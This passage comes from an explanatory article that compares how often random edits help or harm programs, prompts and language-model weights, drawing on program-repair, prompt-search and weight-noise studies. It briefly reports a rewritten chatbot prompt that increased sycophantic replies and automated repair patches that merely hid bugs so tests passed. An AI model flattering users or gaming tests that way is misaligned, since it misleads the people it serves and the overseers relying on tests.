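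Rates are generally lower for real bugs. Renzullo and colleagues measured how often a single neutral edit fixed each of 17 bugs, all but a few of them in large open-source projects. They counted a bug as fixed if the program passed all its tests, including the one that had exposed the bug. The median rate was 0.15%, and rates ranged from 0.022% for the program units to 1.58% for look, a small program that searches a dictionary. About a third of the 41,344 possible edits to units are neutral, so about three of them fix the bug. If the neutral share is similar in the other programs, the share of all edits that are beneficial ranges from about one in 200 to one in 13,000.

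Even this range is too optimistic for a typical bug, because each of the 17 could be fixed with a single edit. When Renzullo and colleagues ran their repair program on 357 real Java bugs, it found patches for only 54, although it could combine many edits. Of those 54 patches, 16 did the same thing as the human programmer's repair. Some of the others merely hid the symptom, for example by replacing the code that reported an error with a harmless statement.

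However, a bug test can detect only one kind of improvement, the repair of a specific fault. Biologists who find that 3–7% of mutations are beneficial can detect a change of a few per cent in growth rate, whereas none of these counts would include an edit that makes a program 2% faster. Petke and colleagues treat the share of edits that pass all tests as an upper bound on improvements in speed or memory use. That bound is 12–34% in their data, and the true figure could be almost anywhere below it. The bug counts therefore probably understate how often a blind edit helps a little.

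### Neutral networks

Neutral edits can make later improvements possible. A neutral network is a set of equally fit versions connected by single edits, so a lineage can move from any version to any other without losing fitness. In each generation, some neutral variants leave more copies than others by chance rather than selection, and the population gradually spreads across the network. Biologists call this process drift. A single edit to a version reached this way may produce an improvement that no single edit to the original could.

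Renzullo, Forrest and Moses (2017), in *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution*, mapped a small part of such a network. They started with a buggy version of the program `look`, copied and deleted code in successive rounds, and kept the variants that broke nothing. The map has 201 versions of the program and shows several different repairs, each in its own cluster. A population spread across the network would therefore be more likely to find a repair than a single searcher would.

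Two neutral edits can together fix a bug, as happened in a Java date-formatting library. The repair required editing two similar functions so that both took the user's regional settings into account. Each edit alone passed the old tests but left the bug in place, and the two together fixed it. None of the 34 other repair programs that Renzullo and colleagues surveyed had fixed this bug, and most of those programs try only one edit at a time.

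In genetics, epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on another. In *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (2018), Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues counted how often epistasis produced repairs in several small C programs. Only 4.63% of the repairs they found, counting duplicates, needed edits that worked together, but these made up 62.5% of the distinct repairs. This is presumably because a random search finds the same few single-edit repairs repeatedly, while there are many more possible pairs of edits and each rarely turns up.

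It is easy to overstate this effect. In their 2023 experiments, Renzullo and colleagues applied many individually neutral edits to units at once. Half of the programs still passed the original tests with 190 edits, and the chance of fixing the bug peaked at 2.2% with 271 edits, a hundred times the chance with one. But the edits did not need to interact to produce this gain. Suppose each neutral edit fixes the bug with probability a, and the chance that the program still works falls exponentially with the number of edits, n. Then

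P(fix) ≈ a × n × e^(−bn)

which is highest at n = 1/b. With a = 0.00022, and b = 0.00365 so that half the programs survive 190 edits, the formula predicts a peak of 2.2% at 274 edits, almost exactly what the team observed. Testing 271 edits together is like buying 271 lottery tickets at once. In most of the patches the team found across their Java bugs, only one or two of the edits turned out to be necessary.

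All of this depends on screening the edits first. When Petke and colleagues applied five random edits in a row without checking each one, only 2–6% of the resulting programs passed. In a lineage under selection, this screening happens automatically.

Drift can also change how well a program tolerates further edits. Schulte and colleagues started with an insertion sort of 175 assembly instructions and kept a population of 100 variants, adding one neutral edit to each variant per round. After 250 rounds, the programs still passed the sorting tests, and a larger share of new edits to them was neutral than at the start. Part of the increase came from useless extra instructions that could be changed without harm, but the share still rose, by less, when the team did not let the programs grow longer. Variants that tolerate edits produce more working offspring, so they gradually take over, as the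 sturdier virus did. The experiment covered one very small program, and the team did not test whether the sturdier versions were closer to an improvement.

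## What do random edits to prompts do?

Random edits break prompts far less often than they break code, because a language model gives some answer to almost any text, while a program with a missing bracket usually does not run. In the experiments so far, they have also improved prompts far more often than code, partly because many of the starting prompts were poor.

Researchers have tried three kinds of edit:

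- Meaningless changes alter the layout or add irrelevant text but leave the instructions alone. Someone might replace "Answer:" with "ANSWER -" or with a few random words.
- Blind phrase edits delete, swap or paraphrase parts of the instructions at random. One such search removed the definition of toxicity from a prompt that asked a model to pick the less toxic of two texts.
- Guided rewrites respond to failures. After analysing a mental-health chatbot's conversations, one system added an instruction to give practical help with practical problems instead of looking for a hidden emotional meaning.

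Most experiments with blind edits date from 2022 to 2024 and are now outdated, because they used much weaker models than current agents do.

### Random strings in place of "Answer:"

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, took the word "Answer:", which often stands between a question and the model's reply, and replaced it with random text. Some of the strings were random tokens (words and word fragments) from the model's vocabulary. Others were phrases that the model itself produced, either from nothing or after it had seen three examples of the task. The team scored each string on 64 examples. On a task that sorts news articles into four topics, these shares of the strings beat "Answer:":

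| Model | Random tokens | Phrases from nothing | Phrases after examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 37.1% | 20.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70.6% | 42.6% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.4% | 14.6% | 13.9% |

The average share of helpful strings is 40%, whereas at best about one blind code edit in 200 fixed a bug in the programs that Renzullo and colleagues studied. This comparison favors prompts, because a code edit had to repair one specific fault, while a random string only had to produce some gain on 64 examples, and some of those gains must be luck. "Answer:" was also a poor starting point for GPT-2 XL on the news task, where it averaged 50.6% and the average string of random tokens scored 57.9%. Across all nine tasks in the study, an unselected random string scored 0.7 to 8.6 points below "Answer:" on average, depending on the model, so the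 share of helpful strings is probably lower on most other tasks.

A string that helps on one task can greatly reduce accuracy on another. With GPT-2 XL, the string "Alc messenger SYSTEM precipitation" raised accuracy on the news task from 43.8% to 79.7%. It also cut accuracy at labeling film reviews as positive or negative from 81.2% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

The gains were much smaller for models trained to follow instructions. When the team kept the best of 160 random-token strings and tested it on fresh examples, three such models gained an average of 1.3 to 2.7 points across the nine tasks, compared with 6.1 to 11.8 for four models without that training. Current agents use instruction-trained models, so the bottom row of the table (14–21%) is probably the best guide to them.

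Lu and colleagues also tried 160 random strings with Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems. The average string scored 37.8%, almost the same as the popular phrase "Let's think step by step" (38.3%). The best string reached 47.3%, but luck alone could produce that large a gain. The scores are multiples of 1/64, so each test apparently used 64 questions. If each string changed whether the model got six of those questions right, and each change was equally likely to fix an answer or break one, the best of 160 strings would score about 9 points above the average.

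Randomly drawn prompts were nonetheless hard to beat. On seven classification tasks, the best random-token strings averaged 73.7%, and the best phrases written after examples averaged 76.0%. EvoPrompt, an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variations, averaged 77.1%.

### Formats that mean the same

Punctuation and spacing also affected the performance of models tested in 2023. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts of the same prompt, with different separators, capital letters and numbering styles. They drew ten layouts for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

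In 14% of comparisons between two sizes of LLaMA-2, the model that led by at least 2 points with one prompt layout trailed by at least 2 points with another. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so most were probably not due to chance. A layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

Sclar and colleagues did not count how many layouts beat a given original, but symmetry gives a rough answer. If the original is an arbitrary pick from a set of equivalent layouts, then on average half of the others score higher. Once a search has kept the best of n random layouts, the chance that the next one beats it is

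P(improvement) = 1 / (n + 1)

which is 9% after ten layouts and 0.6% after 160. The beneficial fraction of meaningless changes can therefore be anything from 50% to almost nothing, depending on how many alternatives somebody has already tried.

### Deleting and swapping phrases

*GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) split instructions into phrases and edited them at random. Each round made one edit to each of five copies of the prompt, either deleting a phrase, swapping two, paraphrasing one or restoring one deleted earlier. The best copy replaced the current prompt if it scored higher on 100 examples. A search lasted at most ten rounds, or 50 edits. On examples not used in the search, from eight two-choice tasks, accuracy rose by 9.4 points for GPT-2 XL, 4.3 for a small InstructGPT model and 2.4 for a larger one.

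Prasad and colleagues report the result of the whole search but not how many individual edits helped. Still, a search of 50 edits can succeed regularly only if at least a few per cent of the edits help.

The edits raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 49.5% to 58.9%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 59.8%. Many successful edits may only have changed how often the model gave each of the two answers. In one task, the original prompt asked the model to label tweets as positive or negative. The larger InstructGPT model was more accurate with an edited prompt that reads, in full, "in this task, you are given a text from tweets . In this task."

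A prompt with no question in it could work because the model didn't have to write an answer. The experimenters compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two permitted labels and took the higher one. An agent has to write its answer, so it may not give a permitted one if an edit deletes the list of permitted answers from its prompt.

Deleting single words can also help. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started from a popular prompt for arithmetic problems, "Let's work this out step by step to be sure we have the right ...". InstructGPT solved 81.5% of the problems with this prompt. A search then deleted five words, leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", and accuracy rose to 86.7%. Because the search selected this prompt for its score, the result shows that such improvements exist, but not how common they are.

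In *Exploring the Prompt Space of Large Language Models through Evolutionary Sampling*, Saletta and Ferretti (2024) built prompts from interchangeable parts, such as 100 wordings of the request and 100 ways to say "think step by step", and let random mutations swap one part for another. They tested more than 11,000 prompts on two models with 7 billion weights each. In some tasks the population's average score fell over the generations, even though better prompts left more offspring, which suggests that the typical change did harm.

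On the full question sets, the winning prompts beat the plain request in only 8 of 16 model-task combinations. The largest gain, from 8% to 86% on a two-choice task, probably reflects a faulty parent prompt. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 8% suggests that the model mostly failed to answer in the required form.

### Are newer models still this sensitive?

Newer models still depend heavily on the information in their prompts. Fernandes and colleagues tested two prompts for a game-playing agent running on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The plain prompt listed the possible actions, and the guided one also defined success for each kind of task. The agent succeeded in 29.3% of episodes with the plain prompt and 58.5% with the guided one. On tasks that required picking up an object, the success rates were 17% and 81%.

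Part of this sensitivity comes from the scaffold. A second agent used the same model but made one call to describe the scene and another to choose the action. It succeeded 59.8% of the time with the plain prompt and 65.5% with the guided one.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large effects with DeepSeek-V3.1. The best prompts raised accuracy on fresh questions by 7 to 19 points on three tasks.

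However, both studies changed the content of the prompts. Neither varied punctuation or layout alone, so they cannot show whether a current model still reacts to a missing colon. Instruction-trained models gained little from random strings in 2023, which suggests that current models may be less sensitive to such changes, but GPT-3.5's performance varied widely between layouts, which suggests that they may still be sensitive. The two findings are compatible if the starting prompt was already good, because random changes could then do a lot of harm and little good.

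### The shape of the prompt landscape

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each version of a genome is a place and its fitness is the height. In a smooth landscape, neighbouring versions have similar fitness, and a series of small improvements can raise fitness a long way. In a rugged landscape, a small change can sharply reduce fitness, and a series of improvements soon stops at a minor peak, where every neighbouring version is worse but fitter versions exist farther away.

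A search that shortens a prompt word by word can get stuck at many different prompts, where no further single deletion raises the score. Wang and colleagues deleted words one at a time, kept only deletions that raised the score, and repeated the search with the words in different random orders. The runs ended at different prompts with clearly different scores. The team's standard method avoids getting stuck at some of these prompts by also accepting slightly harmful deletions, as long as the score stays above 96% of the best so far.

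They also drew 1,000 shortened prompts at random and compared them with 1,000 from an evolutionary search. They counted a prompt as a success if it beat the average result of their standard method. As the starting prompts got longer, the success rate of random drawing fell towards zero relative to that of the evolutionary search. Good prompts make up a smaller share of the possibilities when the starting prompt is longer, and a search that builds on earlier successes is better at finding them.

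Zhu and colleagues measured ruggedness directly. They collected the prompts that their searches had kept for three tasks and used an embedding model to turn each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance d between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and it is zero if the lists point the same way. For all pairs at about the same distance, the team calculated half the average squared difference in accuracy, a quantity that geostatisticians call the semivariogram:

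γ(d) = ½ × average of (accuracy₁ − accuracy₂)²

They then fitted a curve to the results:

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁ × (1 − e^(−d/r))

Here c₀ is the difference in score that remains even between nearly identical prompts, which is mostly measurement noise, and c₁ is the variance that depends on distance. The range, r, sets how quickly scores become less similar as the distance between prompts, d, grows. Ignoring noise, the correlation between the scores of two prompts is e^(−d/r).

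| Task | Prompts | Range r | Correlation at d = 0.1 | Correlation at d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: turn descriptions of financial formulas into executable expressions | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld: complete multi-step tasks in simulated apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER: label terms in financial text | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

FiNER is much smoother than the other two. Zhu and colleagues explain that a rule which separates two similar labels often helps with related labels. They describe r as the distance at which scores become effectively uncorrelated, but their formula gives a correlation of 0.37 at that distance and 0.05 at three times that distance.

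The same fit gives a rough estimate of how much a small edit changes accuracy. The expected squared difference in true accuracy between two prompts is 2c₁(1 − e^(−d/r)), where c₁ is at most the total variance that the team reports. For an edit that moves a prompt by d = 0.01, the typical change in accuracy is therefore at most about 2.0 points on Formula, 2.4 on AppWorld and 0.8 on FiNER. If the curve holds at such short distances, most small edits that keep the prompt coherent are neutral to within a few points.

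Random edits could well do worse than this. Every prompt in the analysis had ranked among the best at some point in a search, so the fit describes good prompts and includes few sharp drops in performance. A layout change, such as a different separator, hardly alters a prompt's meaning, so it should move the prompt only a tiny distance, yet Sclar and colleagues found that it can change accuracy by many points. In this analysis, such jumps would be included in c₀, along with the noise. Performance may well vary fairly smoothly with a prompt's meaning but abruptly with its layout, at least for older models.

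### Guided rewrites with and without selection

Fernandes and colleagues studied an agent that moves through small grid worlds, where it fetches keys, opens doors and puts objects next to each other. In each of 20 cycles, one language model reads recorded episodes and lists the faults, and another rewrites the prompt to correct them. A rewrite normally has to pass two tests, first on recent episodes and then on a fixed set of 20 episodes.

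With this filter, 2–13% of cycles ended with an accepted rewrite, depending on how large a gain the rule required. A cycle could test several rewrites, so the acceptance rate per rewrite was lower. Hu and Tang's rewrites beat their parents more often (16% of the time on held-out tasks, even in late rounds), but any gain counted there. In 12 of 59 cases, the last rewrite that a run accepted had not increased the number of successful episodes in the second test, presumably because the reward also rises when the agent finishes sooner.

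The team then accepted every rewrite, whatever its score. Runs still produced good prompts, but later rewrites lost them, and on fresh episodes the final prompt did worse than the best prompt from the same run. The drop was especially large on the hardest task, putting one object next to another, where the agent rarely succeeds and a single bad change can undo the progress.

This experiment doesn't isolate drift, because it removed selection and made the editor worse at the same time. The rewriting model normally receives information about which of its earlier proposals passed, and it loses that information when all of them pass. The rewrites were also attempts at improvement, so blind edits would presumably degrade a prompt faster. However, the prompts got worse without becoming useless, whereas only 2–6% of the programs that Petke and colleagues tested still passed after five unchecked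 edits.

A few edits also greatly improved success on the hardest task. The guided prompt initially succeeded in 8.3% of episodes. Four runs that started from it and used the more permissive first test accepted two to six rewrites each and ended at 63–78%. No run that started from the plain prompt got above 13.3%. The rewrites seem to have depended on instructions that only the guided prompt contained, much as one code edit can depend on another.

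Zhu and colleagues tested 19 rewritten prompts for the mental-health chatbot on real users over eight rounds and measured how many users came back the next day. After allowing for noise, they estimated that the true effects, relative to the prompt in use, had a mean of +1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 71% of the rewrites helped, and 30% helped by more than 2%.

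Whether users return is arguably a closer measure of fitness than a benchmark score, since demand affects how many copies of a chatbot a company runs. But the test covered only 19 prompts, and clinicians had reviewed all of them beforehand. The measure also missed the harm from one rewrite, which did acceptably on returning users but raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7% to 13.8%. The team rejected that rewrite because of a separate safety check.

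### Does a long agent prompt behave like a short one?

None of these teams deleted random sentences from a long agent prompt and counted the results. Indirect evidence suggests that neutral and lethal edits are both more common in such a prompt than in a short benchmark prompt.

Many instructions in an agent's prompt matter only some of the time. The guided prompt for the grid worlds explains how to open a locked door, which is irrelevant when the mission is to walk to a ball. Deleting that explanation would be neutral on most missions and harmful on a few. Improvements to a prompt can also be specific to certain tasks. Fernandes and colleagues tested prompts they had optimised for the other four tasks on the task of putting objects next to each other, and none succeeded more than 15% of the time.

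Other parts of an agent's prompt specify the output format that the scaffold needs. The grid-world agent must end each reply with a line that begins "ACTION:" and names one of the permitted actions. If an edit removes that instruction, the scaffold may not find an action to carry out, and the agent then fails every task. Edits to the names and arguments of tools can cause the same failure. In these parts of the prompt, as in code, changing one word can stop the agent from working at all.

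Long tasks can also magnify small effects. Suppose an agent must get 45 steps right, about the average length of the door-opening episodes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 64% of its tasks. An edit that lowers this to 98.5% reduces the completion rate to 51%. Real agents can often recover from a wrong step, which reduces the effect. AppWorld, where the agent works in many steps, was about as rugged as Formula, where it gives a single answer.

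## What does random noise in a model's weights do?

Adding a small random number to every weight of a large language model usually leaves it working about as well as before. Some noisy copies score higher than the original, and in one experiment most copies of the largest model did at least as well. Later tests suggest that much of this improvement comes from luck or from the noise fixing how the model formats its answers, though in some models at least a few per cent of noisy copies do seem to be much better at a given task. Flipping a single bit in a stored weight nearly always does nothing, but it occasionally ruins the model.

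### How often a noisy copy matches the original

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, drew noise from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.001 and added it to every weight of a trained model. About two-thirds of the weights therefore moved by less than 0.001. They define solution density as the probability that such noise raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

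Here θ is the full list of weights, ε is the noise and s is the score. If m is above zero, δ(m) is the beneficial fraction, counting only noise that raises the score by at least m. If m is zero, δ(m) also counts noise that leaves the score unchanged.

Gan and Isola tested models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They made 500 noisy copies of each size and tested them on two sets of maths problems. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%, but the 8% means little because the smallest model solves almost no Countdown problems.

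Luck alone would produce almost the same shares, even though they are far larger than the one code edit in several hundred that fixes a bug. In the earlier example of neutral edits that flip 20 of 200 answers, 41% beat the parent and 18% tie with it, so 59% match or beat it. Gan and Isola also measured density at a sampling temperature of 1, where even an unchanged model gives different answers from run to run. The figures for the largest model are therefore what we would expect if the noise had hardly any real effect on it.

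Luck cannot explain the 0%, though, because all 500 noisy copies of the smallest model did worse on GSM8K, so the noise damaged them. Larger models clearly tolerate noise better, but it is less clear that they also have more improvements nearby. Gan and Isola offer some evidence that they do, reporting that density rises with model size for several margins, including a gain of 5%. However, a model that suffers less damage will also clear any fixed margin by luck more often.

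(A bug in their code gave blocks of weights with the same shape identical noise. It seems not to matter much: in a check on Countdown, their method reached 54.0% with the bug and 55.6% without it.)

### Format and reasoning

Gan and Isola also turned the noise into a training method. They drew up to 5,000 noisy copies, kept the 50 that scored best on 200 training questions, and let those 50 vote on each new question. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, this committee answered 86.7% of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly. Compared with the original model, the answers changed as follows:

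- On 19.0% of the questions, the original had found the right number but written it in the wrong format, and the committee fixed the format.
- On 12.3%, the original had the wrong number and the committee had the right one.
- On 0.7%, the original was right and the committee was wrong.

About 60% of the newly correct answers were format repairs. The checker accepted an answer only if it came after four hash signs. By this standard the original model scored about 56%, compared with 79.8% in Gan and Isola's main results, so much of the room for improvement came from the checker's strictness.

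Fixing the format can still help an agent, because its scaffold has to find the answer in the reply. But a developer could probably get most of this benefit by changing one line of the prompt or the scaffold, and once the format is right, later edits can't improve it further.

The 12.3% also overstates what a single noisy copy can do, because voting corrects errors even when the weights are unchanged. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model solved 66.6% of Countdown problems when it gave one answer per problem. A vote over 50 random answers from the unchanged model solved 92.1%, and a vote over 50 selected noisy copies solved 91.7%. An offspring normally inherits one set of weights, so the beneficial fraction depends on how good the single copies are.

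To find out why random noise sometimes helps a trained model, Gan and Isola studied a much simpler network that learns to continue curves. Adding noise to the weights of an untrained network produced no useful continuations. Noise also could not improve how a network trained only on straight lines continued a straight line, because its continuation was already almost perfect. But when they trained the network on a mixture of sine waves, square waves, straight lines and other shapes, different draws of noise led to different kinds of continuation, and a few fitted a given line better than the original network's did. In this case, at least, noise seems to change which of its existing skills a network uses.

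### Better at one task, worse at another

Gan and Isola argue that the improved copies are specialists, which gain on some tasks and lose on others. They scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, ranked the copies on each task, and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure, spectral discordance, is

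D = 1 − average correlation between tasks

D is 0 if the same copies are best at everything, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on the others. It is above 1 if copies that are good at one task tend to be bad at the rest, up to a maximum of 7/6 ≈ 1.17 for seven tasks. D rose steadily with model size.

The specialist account is plausible, but D alone cannot establish it, because luck also gives a D of about 1. If all 500 copies were equally good at everything, their rankings on each task would be random and therefore unrelated. Small models could have a low D simply because noise that damages a model in general lowers its scores on all tasks together. The rise in D might then only mean that larger models escape this general damage. Values clearly above 1 would show a real trade-off between tasks.

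If it is right, an agent that needs many skills will benefit from noise less often than a single benchmark suggests. Suppose noise changes accuracy on each skill by −1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the effects on different skills are independent. Then 37% of noisy copies improve on any one skill. If fitness depends on the average of seven skills, the standard deviation of that average is 3/√7 ≈ 1.1 points, and 19% of copies improve. With 30 skills, only 3% improve, and their gains are much smaller. A lineage whose fitness depends on one narrow task would avoid most of this penalty.

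### Retests on fresh questions

Dufour and colleagues tested the selected copies on held-out questions, which weren't used to select them. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the best single copy gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on the held-out ones, another example of the winner's curse. Selection was barely better than picking a noisy copy at random. On 200 held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen noisy copies averaged 69.4%, and the original scored 67.7%.

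Oddly, the random copies did better than the original on average. In a related experiment, Dufour and colleagues added noise to one group of weights at a time in the first layer of the same model. For several of these groups, 92–98% of the copies beat the original on the selection questions. Taken literally, that would be a far higher fraction of helpful edits than anyone has found for code or bacteria.

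Two explanations are more likely. The original may have scored low on these questions by chance, which would make every copy look good by comparison. Or the original may have some recurring fault when it always writes its most likely next word, and almost any disturbance removes the fault. That would be a real improvement, but a lineage could make it only once. The held-out scores slightly favour this second explanation, though the gap there is three or four questions out of 200.

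The main experiment in the same paper added noise to the model's output scores instead of its weights. Before a language model writes a word, it gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number for each of these entries and added it to that entry's score every time, then selected and combined the best variants as before. This worked about as well as noise in the weights. In a matched comparison on 28 pairs of model and task, the two methods differed significantly on only six, and each did better on three of those.

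They also showed why the two are so similar. When noise is small, its effect on the vocabulary scores is nearly proportional to its size, so a straight-line approximation should predict that effect. At σ = 0.001, the approximation predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's choice of next word. Noise of this size apparently acts mostly by slightly shifting the model's word preferences. However, the largest model in these tests had 7 billion weights, and Gan and Isola found their highest densities at 32 billion.

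Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, retested noisy copies of 18 models. They made 300 copies of each model at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 that did best on 32 GSM8K questions, and scored those 20 on 64 fresh questions. A copy counted as improved if it still wrote fluently and gained at least 10 percentage points on the fresh questions. On average, 20% of the retested copies passed, but the models differed greatly:

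| Model | Share of the top 20 that passed | Minimum share of all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 25% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 1.5% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12% | 0.8% |
| Ten other models | 3% or less | 0.2% or less |

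The last column assumes that none of the 280 rejected copies would have passed. If the first round of selection was no better than a random draw, the share among all 300 would be as high as in the middle column. The average beneficial fraction for gains of this size is therefore between 1.3% and 20%. It could be well above 1.3%, given how little selection achieved in the tests on OLMo.

Luck cannot explain the results at the top of the table, because a neutral edit that flips 12 of 64 answers gains 10 points only about 2% of the time. Luck could explain the results of the bottom ten models, which may have had no large improvements within reach. Format repairs probably explain part of Qwen2.5-3B's success, since Gan and Isola traced most of that model's gain to them.

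The results in the table do not rise steadily with model size, and the 27-billion-weight model did much worse than the 3-billion-weight model. This does not directly contradict Gan and Isola, because they counted ties and a strong model has little room to gain 10 points on school mathematics. Improvements also become rarer as training with evolution strategies continues.

Gröger and colleagues then compared the improved copies with a model they had trained on GSM8K. The trained model also solved the problems that a noisy copy newly solved 1.36 times as often as chance would predict. Noise seems to produce some of the same improvements as training.

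Noise was much worse at changing how a model behaves. The team ran the same search for nine behaviours and found at least one improved copy in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. The behaviours included answering in French, talking like a pirate, writing in bullet points and copying the input. No noisy copy learned to answer in French or talk like a pirate.

### Weights that have already been fine-tuned

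Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, for example on instructions paired with good answers. Most agents use fine-tuned models, as did most of the experiments above, including Gan and Isola's counts with Qwen2.5. To find out what fine-tuning changes, we need to compare the same model with and without it.

Among the retested copies of Qwen2.5-7B, 68% of those made from the base version were improved, compared with 25% of those made from the instruction-trained version. This fits the pattern in adapted bacteria, where the easy improvements have already happened. Llama-3.1-8B seems to show the opposite. Its base version is apparently among the ten models with 3% or less, while its instruction-trained version reached 22%. Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which another team fine-tuned from the same base version, reached 18%. Perhaps the Llama base model followed the task too poorly for small changes to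 show up as 10-point gains.

Noise improved behaviour in 6 of the 27 combinations that involved a base model (22%) and 6 of the 135 that involved a fine-tuned one (4%). All six improvements in base models were in copying the input or echoing it under a stated condition. Fine-tuned models presumably follow such simple instructions already.

Gan and Isola's voting committees also raised scores more for the base version of OLMo-3-7B than for the instruction-trained version, by an average of 19.6 points compared with 10.3 across seven tasks. The gap was largest on putting a story's sentences in order, where the base version gained 40.4 points and the instruction-trained version gained 0.5. The answer to that task must be only a list of letters, so much of the base version's gain there probably came from formatting its answers correctly.

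### Random changes to adapters and training data

Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. Gröger and colleagues found that most of an adapter's effect is the same for every input. When they replaced its varying output with its average, the model kept 85% of the adapter's gain on reasoning and knowledge tasks. They could therefore use a simpler "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector (a list of numbers) at each layer of the model.

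An experiment tested how exact these trained vectors have to be by changing their length and direction. Across the nine behaviours and 18 models, a typical vector kept at least 90% of its gain when its length was 0.80 to 1.34 times the original, or when it was rotated by up to 34 degrees. It kept half of its gain at 0.61 to 1.86 times the original length, or with rotations of up to 50 degrees.

We can translate this into random noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to any given one. Noise that is r times as long as the trained vector therefore turns it by an angle of

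angle = arctan(r)

and stretches it by a factor of √(1 + r²). For a rotation of 34 degrees, r is 0.67 and the vector becomes 21% longer, which is also within the tolerated range. So random noise about two-thirds as long as the adapter's own vector should cost only a little more than a tenth of its gain, if the two changes do not make each other much worse. Most smaller random edits to such an adapter would be close to neutral.

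The team measured how much of a trained vector's gain remained after adding noise, but not how often the noisy vector outperformed the original, so the results do not show whether noise can improve a vector. In OLMo-2-7B, trained shift adapters made the model answer in 38 to 41 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai script, while a random vector of the same length produced none of the 42.

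The same measurements help explain where noise in the full weights succeeds. Some behaviours tolerate large changes to their vector, while others require an almost exact match, which a random edit is less likely to produce. The noise search found an improved copy in 17% of cases among the most tolerant quarter of model-behaviour combinations and in none among the least tolerant quarter.

Random changes to training data affect the weights less directly. In one experiment, Gröger and colleagues randomly labeled lists of made-up words and trained a shift adapter on 300 or 1,000 of the lists. On new lists, the model chose the right one of three labels 33–38% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The experiment did not measure whether training on random labels harmed the model's other skills.

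However, Gan and Isola point to an earlier finding that models sometimes improve when trained with random rewards. They suggest that if most small changes to the weights raise the score on a task, a change in a random direction will often raise it too. A good test would use the models whose noisy copies nearly all beat the original. If those originals scored low by chance or because they wrote answers in the wrong format, the benefit of random rewards might have a similarly mundane cause.

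### Flipping single bits

Computers store each weight as a short row of bits, and a memory fault can flip one of them. This is a model's closest equivalent to a single-letter mutation in DNA. The size of the effect depends on which bit flips.

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work through the case of bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven hold the digits. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. Flipping one of the digit bits changes a number by at most half. But flipping exponent bit p, counted from zero, multiplies or divides the number by

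2^(2^p)

which is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and about 3 × 10³⁸ for the highest. A flip in the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Later layers then pass this huge number on, and it can swamp everything else the model computes. A flip in the other direction shrinks a number to nearly zero, which usually does little harm.

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and in the temporary values it computes as it runs. When they flipped the highest exponent bit an average of 1.5 times per trial, the model scored close to chance on a multiple-choice science test in 10 of 100 trials. At an average of 0.15 flips, this happened in 1 of 100. Both results imply that about 7% of these flips are fatal. The highest exponent bit is one of 16 bits in each number, so these flips alone would make roughly one in 230 random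 bit flips fatal. By comparison, about a third of single-letter mutations kill an influenza virus. Most of the flips in this experiment hit temporary values, though, which copies of the model would not inherit.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. Across 13 tasks, average accuracy fell by at most about 5 points, and usually by much less. Flipping a bit in the stored weights before the model processed its prompt lowered average accuracy on a set of science questions from 76.3% to 74.9%. The drop would be the same if about 3% of the flips reduced the model to guessing among four answers and the other 97% did nothing.

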